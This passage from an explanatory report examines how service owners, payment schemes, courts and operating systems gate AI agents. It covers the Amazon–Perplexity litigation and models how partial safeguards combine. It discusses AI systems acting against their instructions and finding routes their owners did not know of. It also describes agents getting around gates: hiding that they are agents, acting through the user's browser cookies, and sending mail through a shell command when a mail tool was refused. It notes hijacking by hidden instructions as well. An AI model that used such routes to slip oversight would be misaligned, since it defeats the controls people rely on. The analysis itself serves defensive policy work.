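A quota affects a business far more than an individual. Google's Standard tier for its MCP servers allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and each Workspace product. The old interfaces have separate quotas, but this figure gives an idea of the scale. If an assistant makes 50 Gmail requests a day for each user, one project can serve 100 people. A company with 10,000 customers would have half a request a day for each. A hobbyist with a private project would have all 5,000, enough for an agent to send a thousand emails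 overnight.

From April, according to Gerke, Google will charge projects in the higher tier for every MCP request to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, starting with the first. Google estimates that more than 99% of active developers stay within the free quotas, so the charges, too, will fall mainly on the large providers.

### Whether an outside agent can send email

The second disagreement is about what an agent can do once it complies. On 26 November, Smith reported that Google's Gmail server could search and read mail, create drafts and sort messages, but could not send, reply, forward or edit an existing draft. Google had tools for these actions but, according to its documentation, reserved them for partners, and it had not said who qualified. Anthropic's own connector for Claude was advertised as able to send, reply and forward. An independent developer's agent could therefore draft an email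 but not send it, even with the user's permission.

The next day, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the documentation now covered sending, replying and forwarding, along with four other mailbox tools. Google could document a tool that it offers only to partners, but Kowalski also explains which scopes a developer needs and how the calls count toward the free quota, which would be of little use if ordinary developers were still excluded. According to Mynavi News, Google was introducing the changes over about two weeks from 24 November, which would explain why two reports a day apart differ.

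Google has therefore probably opened sending to developers in general, or is now doing so, and the partner restriction that Smith described is probably out of date. The change would matter a great deal to small developers, but Google would still decide which agents may send from Gmail and which emails need a person's approval.

### How Google would know that a program is an agent

A program's developer is the first to classify it. According to Smith, Google has added a checkbox to the settings of an OAuth client where the developer declares that the client serves an AI tool. The addendum forbids disguising an agent to avoid the classification, with the same penalties as for using the wrong interface.

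The MCP servers reject a client if its developer leaves the box unticked, but the developer loses little if the old interfaces accept it. Google can't distinguish such an agent from an ordinary mail program by its requests. The agent can send email without the confirmation that a declared agent would need, and its project can pay for higher quotas. A developer who declares an agent therefore accepts more restrictions than one who conceals it.

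Google can look for undeclared agents by checking for programs that read and answer mail at all hours, faster than a person could. It reviews many applications that request sensitive scopes before the public can use them, and it can compare what a product advertises with what its developer declared. A company that sells an email agent to thousands of customers would be foolish to hide it, because the product's marketing would reveal it and losing access to Gmail could end the business.

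As Smith notes, the addendum's definitions are broad enough that they plausibly cover a short private script that passes the user's own inbox to a model. Google has not addressed hobby use directly. A backup program and an agent may both read every email in an account, so traffic alone may not distinguish them, and a hobbyist who never ticks the box will probably escape notice. The user can also avoid OAuth clients by letting the agent work in a browser that is signed in to Gmail.

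The rule is still useful because most people use assistants from large companies, which will comply. Google's gate will probably work for the agents that most Gmail users have, but be weak against an individual programmer who wants to avoid it.

### Payments

Banks and card networks already verify who is paying. European rules, for example, require a bank to check two independent factors for most online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and to tie the approval to the specific amount and payee. An agent that has only the card number can't complete such a payment until the user approves it on their phone. Someone who wants an agent to buy things while they sleep therefore needs the bank's cooperation, or a merchant and bank that don't ask for this approval.

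Payment companies have published several schemes that would let an agent pay more easily. The schemes differ in how they identify the agent and how they record what the user has authorized it to buy.

| Scheme | Published by | How the agent is identified | What limits the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay, April 2025 | Mastercard | Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token in place of the card number | Rules that the cardholder sets for that agent |
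| Agent Payments Protocol, September 2025 | Google, with more than 60 other companies | The agent presents signed credentials | Mandates that the user signs |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, September 2025 | OpenAI and the payments company Stripe | The merchant deals with a known application, initially ChatGPT | A payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry time |
| Trusted Agent Protocol, October 2025 | Visa | The agent signs its web requests with a key that the merchant can check | The merchant's and card issuer's usual checks |

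Google's protocol deals most directly with supervision. Suppose a user wants a hotel room in Lyon for under €150 a night. If the user is at the computer, the agent puts together a booking and the user signs a cart mandate, a record of the exact room and price, with a key on the user's device. If the user wants to sleep while the agent waits for a cheaper room, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, which states what the agent may buy and under which conditions. The agent can then complete the purchase alone if it finds a room that meets those conditions.

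In the version that Google published in September 2025, the card network and the bank that issued the card receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present for the purchase. The bank can accept a €140 hotel booking made without the user present and still require the user's fresh approval for a €4,000 watch.

Here, the user signs with a key that the agent should not control, and anyone in the chain can check that nobody altered the terms afterwards. An ordinary tool call has no equivalent. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google published a related format, Verifiable Intent, which links the cardholder's instructions to the resulting payment.

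A signature does not show that the user thought about the terms. The schemes will record even a mandate as loose as "any hotel in Europe, up to €5,000". A signed mandate also lets the agent act unsupervised more often than before, since the user no longer has to approve each purchase. The schemes let the bank see that a purchase was delegated and refuse it, but the companies behind them also hope agents will make more purchases.

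An agent can avoid the schemes by filling in a checkout page as a person would. The bank may still ask for the second factor, so this route works best for small purchases and saved cards. Cryptocurrency is the larger gap, and Stein found that many of the new payment servers handle it. If a wallet's secret key is stored on the user's computer, an agent can sign a transfer itself, and the signature proves only that the signer had the key. Exchanges and some issuers of digital coins can still freeze funds, but often only after the transfer.

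### Owners gate for commercial reasons

Service owners decide which agents to admit, and they compete with some of them. Google sells its own assistant, Gemini, inside its Workspace applications, and its new rules apply to outside agents. The addendum bans using Workspace data to build a competing product. Business customers and developers have already complained that the rules could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

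In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude companies whose main offering on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant. OpenAI and others had used the interface to offer their assistants as contacts that people could message. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions. Meta said that the interface was for businesses serving their customers and that the chatbots burdened its systems. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

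Meta's refusal worked, as OpenAI and Microsoft announced before the deadline of 15 January 2026 that ChatGPT and Copilot would leave WhatsApp. Neither company could technically stay on WhatsApp's interface without Meta's consent. People who had used ChatGPT there could still use it in its own app, so Meta controlled access only through WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own investigation that month. Brazil's competition authority also moved to suspend the terms in January 2026. In February the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, and in March Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for twelve months in return for a fee.

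The chatbots on WhatsApp mostly answered messages and did not act on users' accounts, so the rule was not an autonomy gate. It does show that an owner is technically able to refuse more than the law allows. If Google let Gemini send email without a confirmation that it required of all other agents, or kept some tools for chosen partners, it could expect similar questions from the authorities. A rule that applied equally to the owner's own agent would be easier to defend and better evidence that the owner's concern was safety.

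A gate introduced for commercial reasons can still be effective. Google's confirmation step will stop a hijacked assistant from emailing a customer list to a stranger, whatever Google's reasons for introducing it. Sometimes commercial and safety motives also coincide. Buildkite presumably offers read-only access because cautious customers would not otherwise connect their agents. But a commercial gate lasts only until its owner sees more profit in admitting agents without it, and the owner can then remove it as quickly as it was introduced.

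### Owners protect their own accounts

An owner has good reason to prevent harm that would also hurt its own business. A bank may have to refund fraudulent payments. If a mail company's customers send spam, other mail companies will reject its email, so it limits how much each account can send. Both owners will therefore restrict agents that commit fraud or send spam.

Online services have less reason to act when an agent harms others than when it harms the service itself. Suppose an agent uses a mailbox to send fifty voters fifty different messages, all persuasive and false. The mail company sees an account well under its sending limit, with a valid token and perhaps a user who confirms every message. Recipients might complain, but the company has lost nothing. It lacks the information to judge whether the user should have an agent that does this, and it has little incentive to ask.

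The same applies if the agent spreads its work over several services. It could find people's addresses through one company, write a document in another company's editor and send it through a third, and each owner would see an ordinary request. In GTG-1002's campaign, the victims owned the services, but the attackers got in with stolen credentials. An owner's gate then has to distinguish a thief with a valid token from the customer the token belongs to. The owner can revoke the token once it notices the theft, which the model provider can't do, but the three-hour intrusion in Anthropic's report would have left it little time.

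Defenders of the gate can answer that each owner knows its own service best, and that a bank has done its part if it protects its customers' money. This division of labor is fair, but under it owners' gates will cover harms to account holders much better than harms to the public.

### Many owners have no reason to refuse

Most companies that publish an MCP server want agents to use it. Miro, for example, would gain little by turning away any of the AI clients that connect to its server. An online shop makes a sale when it accepts an agent's order, and a confirmation step loses it some sales because some customers will abandon the purchase when the prompt appears.

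A small company may also lack the staff to judge agents. Google has the engineers to build separate clients, an audit log and approval policies, and enough customers to justify them. A firm with five programmers is more likely to put an existing login product in front of its server or leave the server open.

Autonomy gates are easier to enforce because a few companies hold a large share of the world's mailboxes, payment cards and shared documents. These accounts are also where an unsupervised agent can do the most damage to an ordinary user. If those companies required confirmation for the riskiest actions, it would matter less that thousands of small services did not. But their checks would only cover harm done through their own accounts.

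If Gmail's prompts annoyed people enough, another mail company could compete by advertising that it never interrupts an agent. Switching would mean changing addresses and transferring old messages, so few people would do it for this reason alone. Businesses that send large amounts of automated email are more likely to switch, since they already choose among specialist providers by price and convenience.

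### How far an owner's refusal reaches

A service owner issues the tokens for its own accounts, so it can see when access is granted. It can also see and refuse every action. It normally cannot see which model is behind the calls or whether anyone is supervising, and it may rely on a checkbox to learn whether the caller is an agent. Google's confirmations and the signed payment mandates partly make up for this by getting an answer directly from the user. A mandate signed on the user's phone does this more reliably than a prompt that the host application can answer.

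A service's refusal of an agent holds when the user needs a particular account, because no other service offers an equivalent. A user who wants an agent to answer the mail in a Gmail inbox will always need Gmail. An office worker is even more restricted, because the employer can revoke an agent's access through the administrator's console. A user who only needs a general capability, such as sending email to strangers or storing files, can open an account with another service.

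A rule that applies only to agents is easier to evade than one that applies to everyone. If a service lets agents send fewer emails than people, an agent can send more by posing as a person, and its user will often be willing to help. Posing as a person doesn't get an agent around a cap that applies to every account.

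## Browsers, command lines and local programs

An agent that works in its user's own browser, through the same pages and under the same login, can pass for the user without any deliberate disguise. The service then has no separate token to revoke. A command line or a local MCP server also lets the agent act without any tool the service's owner published.

### Clicking through the user's own pages

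Suppose the user lets the email assistant control the browser instead of connecting it to the mail company's server. The host application captures the open page, as a picture or as a list of buttons and text fields, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a call like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "browser_click",
  "arguments": {"element": "Send button", "ref": "e41"}
}
```

The application clicks the button, captures the page again and sends the new capture to the model to get the next step. With a few tools for opening an address, clicking, typing and scrolling, an agent can use almost any website built for people.

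When an assistant uses a browser in which the user is signed in to email, the mail company receives the cookie it issued at sign-in. A cookie has no scopes, so the assistant can do whatever the user can, including deleting the mailbox, unless the company asks for the password again.

The company's hourly cap and any confirmation on the user's phone still apply, but the company can no longer block the agent without also blocking the user.

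A gateway does not help much here because it receives the same `browser_click` call whether the click opens a message, sends one or deletes a folder. It could restrict the agent to certain websites, but reading and sending messages happen on the same site.

### One approved tool and forty refused ones

A company that reviews fifty tools might approve nine narrow ones and a command line, and refuse the other forty. The agent can then probably do much of what the forty refused tools would have allowed. Instead of calling `sendEmail`, it can write this:

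```json
{
  "name": "bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "mail -s \"Thursday's meeting\" dana@office.example < draft.txt"
  }
}
```

If the laptop has a configured mail program, Dana gets the same email without the use of an MCP server. A reviewer who searched the approved list for tools that send email would have found none.

A command line can replace MCP for many purposes. Command-line programs usually come with help text, which a model can read much as it reads the descriptions in an MCP tool list. Many services publish their own command-line programs, as Google does for Workspace. If a service has none, the agent can write a short script that calls its web API. A company that banned MCP but left its agents a command line would therefore mainly lose the records that MCP makes easy to collect.

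The command line does not remove the need for credentials, however. The mail program in the example works because someone has already given it access to an account, and the account's owner can withdraw that access. A browser depends on a login in the same way.

A gate on a general-purpose tool has to control what the tool can reach. An agent with a command line in a sandbox that has no network connection and no saved passwords can write and test a program, but it can't email anybody. An agent in a fresh browser profile can read public websites but not the user's inbox. These restrictions make the agent less useful, which probably explains why many people don't use them. General-purpose tools made up about half of the downloads in Stein's count by February 2026, so reviewers will meet this problem often.

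### Servers that never use the network

A local MCP server runs outside a company's gateway and, unless somebody has confined it, can open any file the user can open. A service's owner can refuse only requests that reach its own systems. Many desktop mail programs, for example, keep a copy of the user's messages on disk, and a local server can search years of email there without contacting the mail provider. Sending a reply requires the provider's systems, so the provider can limit or block replies. Revoking the access token stops the sending but leaves the downloaded messages on disk.

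If an agent overwrites a thesis that exists only on the user's laptop, no one but the user, the model provider, the host application's developer and the operating system's maker could have stopped it.

### How a website can recognize an agent

A website's operator would at least like to know which visitors are agents using a browser. A program normally states its name in each web request, but that statement includes no proof that the name is true.

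Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing, replaces the bare name with a signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent's browser then adds a few lines to each request, roughly like these (with the long values shortened):

```http
GET /cart HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
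Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796652000;expires=1796652300;
  keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

The shop fetches the public key from `agent.example` and checks the signature, which here covers the shop's address, the agent operator's address and a five-minute period. A valid signature shows that somebody with the operator's secret key recently signed a request for this shop. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the same idea to purchases.

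A signature doesn't show that the user wanted the purchase or that anyone is supervising the agent. A company that runs browsers on its own computers can keep its signing key secret, but a program on the user's laptop would have to store a key where the user could copy it.

The larger limitation is that a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is an agent, because people don't sign their requests either. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a shop admit agents it trusts, but to refuse all other agents, the shop must still distinguish them from its human visitors.

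Websites use bot detection to estimate, from a visit's speed, network address and other traits, how likely it is that a program is responsible. Suppose a shop has a million visits a day, agents make 1% of them, and a detector catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 4,950 people. The shop could reasonably respond to a flag with an extra check, but if it blocked every flagged visit, more than a third of the blocked visits would be from people. Agents in the user's own browser are especially hard to identify, since the address, login and shopping history really are the user's.

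In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed a framework in which each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, could have an identifier linked to information about the system. A website could look up whether the system has a safety certification or whom to contact to shut it down, and an investigator could learn whom to question after an incident. They consider IDs most warranted where a system can have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

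| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | A named operator's key signed it recently | Whether the user approved the action |
| Bot-detection score | The visit resembles automated visits | Whose agent it is, and whether the score is right |
| Agent ID | What the issuer vouches for | Whether the issuer is reliable |

Signatures and IDs both depend on operators' cooperation. Operators will cooperate if agents that identify themselves get better treatment, such as fewer extra checks. They have a reason not to identify their agents if a shop blocks every agent that does so, or if declared agents face more restrictions than undeclared ones, as under Google's rules. Sites then have to rely on contract terms against disguise to stop such operators. Amazon has taken one of them to court.

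### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon does not want the assistant in its store.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent on 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity had used its own Amazon accounts to place orders for customers in 2024 and had agreed to stop. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify the agent, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Kaba also accused Perplexity of presenting Comet to Amazon's site as Google's Chrome browser.

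Amazon cited safety and quality. Security researchers had shown that Comet could be hijacked through hidden instructions, and Kaba argued that it might not choose the best price or delivery method. Perplexity answered that an assistant working for a user has "exactly the same permissions you have", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. The company also said that user credentials stay on the user's device and that Amazon mainly wanted to show people advertisements, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon has its own agents, including one that lets customers buy from other brands within its app, so both companies have a commercial interest in what they say is good for users.

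Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of the store while the case continued. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a website can bar an agent even when the customer has allowed it to use their account.

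Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Judge Chesney relied on an earlier case about Facebook. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site.

The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the injunction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity, together with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. On 4 August the court set the injunction aside. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals court ruling on whether users' AI agents may legally access online platforms.

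The court did not ask whether Amazon or the user had the last word. It asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps that the judges considered:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
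3. The servers tell the assistant what to do on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. They also rejected the idea that the assistant was the intruder, because the law punishes a person who gains access and the assistant is a tool. They noted that customers could have faced criminal charges for using the assistant if the court had ruled otherwise.

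The ruling leaves much undecided. It is preliminary, so it concerns who is likely to win, and the judges wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points to a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to restrict access through its terms of service. Because the judges based the ruling on access, they did not settle whether a user's permission counts as authorization once the website's operator has refused it.

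On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

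The case is back before the trial court, and no court has yet ruled on the whole dispute. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, concerning what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant on those devices does more of its work on Perplexity's servers than the desktop version does, the August ruling would protect it less.

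### What a service may still refuse

Amazon doesn't need a court to block an agent that it can recognize. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an assistant that also shops for its users, and declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, although Amazon also complained that the agent did not identify itself. Users saw a popup that described Muse as an unauthorized agent and reminded them that they had agreed to Amazon's conditions.

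The popup addressed customers, whom Amazon's conditions bind most clearly. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who keep using such agents, but it would lose their purchases. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, published on Eric Goldman's law blog. Goldman added a worry that if websites can make visits unlawful through their terms, people may become liable without knowing it. But he also acknowledged that Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents, and he found it hard to explain why the law should ignore that.

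Contract claims can also succeed against the company behind a tool. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and used fake profiles on the site. LinkedIn's hacking claim failed at the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. It is less clear whether Perplexity ever agreed to Amazon's conditions, which may be why its employees' conduct has become important.

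For now, a US service can block an agent even if the user has authorized it, and can enforce its terms against the user. But it can't count on using anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that runs on the user's computer.

Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This is sound legal advice, but it makes gates harder to enforce. An agent on its operator's computers can sign its requests and comes from addresses a website can learn, while an agent in the user's browser is the hardest to distinguish from the user. The August ruling therefore favors the design that websites have the most trouble recognizing. The legal advantage of that design will shrink if courts later allow contract or other claims against developers regardless of where the agent runs.

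### The operating system as a gate

Browsers, command lines and local servers all run on an operating system, which can deny a program access to files, the screen or other programs. Apple, Google and Microsoft have each built restrictions that affect agents.

| System | What an outside agent needs | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Actions that other apps' developers have made available, or websites opened in its own app | No setting lets one app operate another freely |
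| Android | The accessibility permission, to read the screen and press buttons in other apps | The user can grant it |
| Mac | Permissions to record the screen and control other programs | The user can grant them to each program |
| Windows | For Microsoft's separate agent accounts, a setting that an administrator switches on | The user can switch it on, or install an agent that doesn't use these accounts |

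Apple's restriction on the iPhone is the strongest, because even a willing user can't remove it without breaking the phone's security. On Android, Google designed the accessibility permission for people with disabilities, and its app store rules, revised in late 2025, bar ordinary apps from using the permission to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Users can install apps from elsewhere, but Android makes them take an extra step before giving those apps the permission.

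In late 2025, Microsoft previewed agent accounts for Windows 11, a feature it left off by default. An agent with its own account works in a separate session and at first can reach only a few of the user's folders, so Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. But an agent such as OpenClaw can also be an ordinary program that the user installs, which runs with the user's own rights. On a Mac, commands that an agent runs in a terminal window generally use the terminal program's permissions, so a user who has given the terminal access to the whole disk has given it to the agent as well.

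These controls protect people from programs they don't trust. Like a gateway at home, they do little to stop an owner who wants to give an agent more freedom, unless an employer manages the computer.

Like a bank, the maker of an operating system can ask for confirmation in a way that makes it likely a person answered. Windows by default shows requests for administrator rights on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't click, and phones can ask for a fingerprint. If Apple or Microsoft required such confirmation before an agent emailed a stranger or deleted a folder, the agent couldn't approve its own action. But the system would have to know that the program was an agent, and users tired of the prompts would look for the setting that turns them off. Both companies also offer their own assistants, so a rule that applied only to outside agents would meet the same objections as Meta's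 rule for WhatsApp.

All of these permissions, whether a service, an employer or an operating system enforces them, apply to agents that somebody has let in. In 2026, agents also entered systems that nobody had given them access to, so permission rules do not bind an agent that can break in.

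## How partial gates combine, with encryption and email as earlier cases

An agent that breaks into a system has found a route where nobody put a gate. People can get around the gates on models, tools and accounts more easily, for example by using another application, a browser or an open-weight model. If no gate covers every route, it may seem that no gate works.

Computer security has an old version of this inference. Its traditional threat model has one defender and one attacker who keeps trying until something succeeds, so the defender has to block every attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that if every user faced such an attacker, "failure to do everything is equivalent to doing nothing", and almost every security measure would be worthless. Yet most people ignore most precautions and escape regular harm. He attributes this partly to how far users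 outnumber criminals. With two billion people online and, say, two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for every criminal, so most users never meet the persistent attacker that the model assumes.

A gate on an AI system can likewise do some good without covering every route. How much good it does depends on how many people take the other routes and what controls they meet there.

### A model with two routes

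Let *s* be the share of harmful attempts that a gate stops, and *w* the share of users who take a given route. Then:

```
pass rate of a route = (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × (1 − s3) ...
overall pass rate    = w1 × (pass rate of route 1) + w2 × (pass rate of route 2) ...
```

A determined user who knows the routes ignores the weights and takes the route with the highest pass rate.

For example, suppose people use AI assistants to send fraudulent emails (all numbers here are invented). On the usual route, the model provider's refusals stop 50% of attempts, a classifier in the host application stops 60% of the rest, and the mail company stops 80% of what remains, so 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%, get through. On the second route, the sender runs an open-weight model in a program with no checks and uses a small mail company whose filter stops 30%, so 70% get through. If 5% of users take the second route,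 the overall share that gets through is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 70%, or 7.3%. Nearly half of the fraudulent emails that arrive come from that 5%.

If the model provider becomes stricter and stops 90% instead of 50%, the overall rate drops to about 4.3%, provided nobody changes route. But stricter refusals annoy people, and if 10% of users end up on the second route, the rate is 7.7%, slightly worse than before. The break-even point is a little over 9% of users on the second route.

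| Change | Usual route | Second route, and so the determined user | Users on second route | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 70% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Provider stops 90%, nobody moves | 0.8% | 70% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Provider stops 90%, some users move | 0.8% | 70% | 10% | 7.7% |
| A new 50% gate on the second route | 4% | 35% | 5% | 5.6% |
| A new 50% gate that both routes pass | 2% | 35% | 5% | 3.7% |

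In the first three rows, the determined user stays at 70% because the provider's refusals don't affect someone who doesn't use its model. The last row is the best on both measures. The recipients' mail companies could run a gate like this, since every email reaches them regardless of who sent it or which model wrote it.

Users move when a gate gets stronger. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose steeply, according to Böhme and Moore (2010). The banks had expected the decline but underestimated the rise. Böhme and Moore give no totals, so the case shows that fraud moved but not whether total fraud rose.

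They also model a defender who doesn't know which of 25 attacks is cheapest for the attacker. If the defender is very uncertain and has to choose every defense at the outset, the best choice is to buy none. A defender who can add defenses later starts with seven, lets the attacker reveal the weak points, and suffers attacks in about 16% of rounds. This supports putting gates on the routes people currently use, then watching where they go. But each successful attack in the model costs $25,000, against an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn this way.

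### When gates miss the same things

Multiplying the pass rates of several gates gives their combined pass rate only if each gate stops the same share of the attempts that reach it as it would of all attempts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that adding more techniques to one that fails 1% of the time can bring the chance of a joint failure down to one in ten billion, provided the failures are independent. Five techniques with that failure rate would be enough. Nuclear engineers require independent layers of protection because of "common cause failures", in which one event defeats several layers at once (*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the principle).

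In the invented example, suppose half of the fraudulent emails are crude and half are well disguised as invoices. The provider stops 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the disguised ones, the classifier 95% and 25%, and the mail company 100% and 60%. Overall, the gates still stop 50%, 60% and 80%. No crude email gets through, but 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.4, or 27%, of the disguised ones do, so 13.5% of all fraudulent emails get through instead of 4%. In the worst case, the two weaker gates stop nothing that the strongest one misses, and 20% get through. If instead each gate stopped what the others missed, the three together could stop everything.

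In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, for example, testers rejected 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5%). Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people were more likely to miss the commands that the classifier also missed.

The problem may be worse when one AI model checks another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models that resemble it. A provider's refusals and a host application's classifier both depend on a model's reading of the text, and both may come from the same company. A mail company's hourly cap counts messages without reading them, so disguising a message's content doesn't help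 it get past the cap. The cap is crude, but it probably adds more to the other two gates than a third classifier would.

### Four actors

The overall rate describes ordinary users fairly well. They rarely intend harm, and the gates mostly stop their agents' mistakes. They choose routes for convenience, and most will stay on the usual one if it lets them get their work done. The main danger of a strict gate for these users is that it interrupts too often, like the approval prompts that many Claude Code users have switched off.

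A careless company isn't trying to get around anything either, but it decides for many people at once. In the example, the move from 5% to 10% could be a single employer switching its staff to a cheaper assistant with fewer checks. A careless company might also leave an MCP server open to anyone who knows the address, creating a second route without noticing. Such a company is easier to influence than an individual because it has contracts, customers and accounts that it can't replace quickly. An email provider that threatened to suspend the company's accounts would probably get a response the same day.

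The model's pass rate is for one attempt, but a determined misuser takes the weakest route and tries more than once. At 4% per attempt, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account after three attempts, the chance is about 12%. A gate with no penalty for failed attempts is therefore much weaker than its pass rate suggests, which is one reason OpenAI's identity check matters.

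An AI system that acts against its instructions faces different gates. It can't open a bank account or buy a laptop without help, and it can usually use only the routes that its tools and network connection provide. Its owner normally wants to stop it, so a sandbox or home gateway that would be useless against the owner can work well against the agent. But the agent can try many routes quickly, and it may find one that the owner didn't know existed. The model's own refusals also give no protection if the model itself has gone wrong. If the 50% gate in the example was the model's refusal to help, the pass rate on the usual route would double to 8%. A classifier built on a similar model might fail as well, which would leave only credentials, network limits and the service's own checks.

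### When a single success is too many

The averages are not very reassuring if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people want to use an AI system to cause mass deaths and that each has a 70% chance of getting past the gates. It is then practically certain that at least one will. If better gates cut each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 65%. This is why people who worry about catastrophic misuse care little about how many ordinary users a gate stops. They judge the gates by the weakest route open to a determined user.

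Herley's argument is about crime for profit, where gains are finite and attacks cost something. He concedes that a defender could not neglect any defense if an asset were infinitely valuable or attacks were free. Someone who wants to kill people does not need to make a profit. And if the first attack is the one that matters, a defender cannot wait to see which route the attacker takes, as the defender does in Böhme and Moore's model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defense for general-purpose AI, but considers them unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

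The reply is that partial gates also change how many people try, how long they need and whether anyone catches them. If the extra effort and the risk of getting caught deter seven of the ten, and the other three each have a 10% chance, the chance of a catastrophe is 27%. That is still terrible, but far better than near certainty. The delay also helps if companies use it to repair their software.

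Long operations also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If a provider has a 5% chance of noticing each step, it has a 92% chance of noticing at least one step of a 50-step attack. This calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, but a disguise that works for one step may work for all of them, as it did for a while in GTG-1002's campaign.

Cost is the part of the reply that AI is most likely to weaken. Herley argues that cost is the main limit on attackers, and that most kinds of attack don't scale because they take effort for each victim. In spear phishing, for example, the attacker writes to each target using facts about that person. An agent with a browser and a mailbox could do this research for very little money, which would turn an attack that few people had reason to fear into one that reaches everybody. Herley adds that turning access into money is often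 harder than gaining access, since banks can reverse most transfers. Cheaper research wouldn't remove that obstacle, but it doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money.

The overall rate is a reasonable measure of how well a set of gates works for fraud, spam and deleted folders, but the weakest route is a better measure for catastrophic misuse. In that case, gates on the other routes are useful mainly for the time and evidence they provide.

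### Encryption export controls

In the 1990s the United States tried to control encryption, a technology that people could copy. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. US companies needed a license to export products with strong encryption, but software with keys of 40 bits or fewer was easier to export. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

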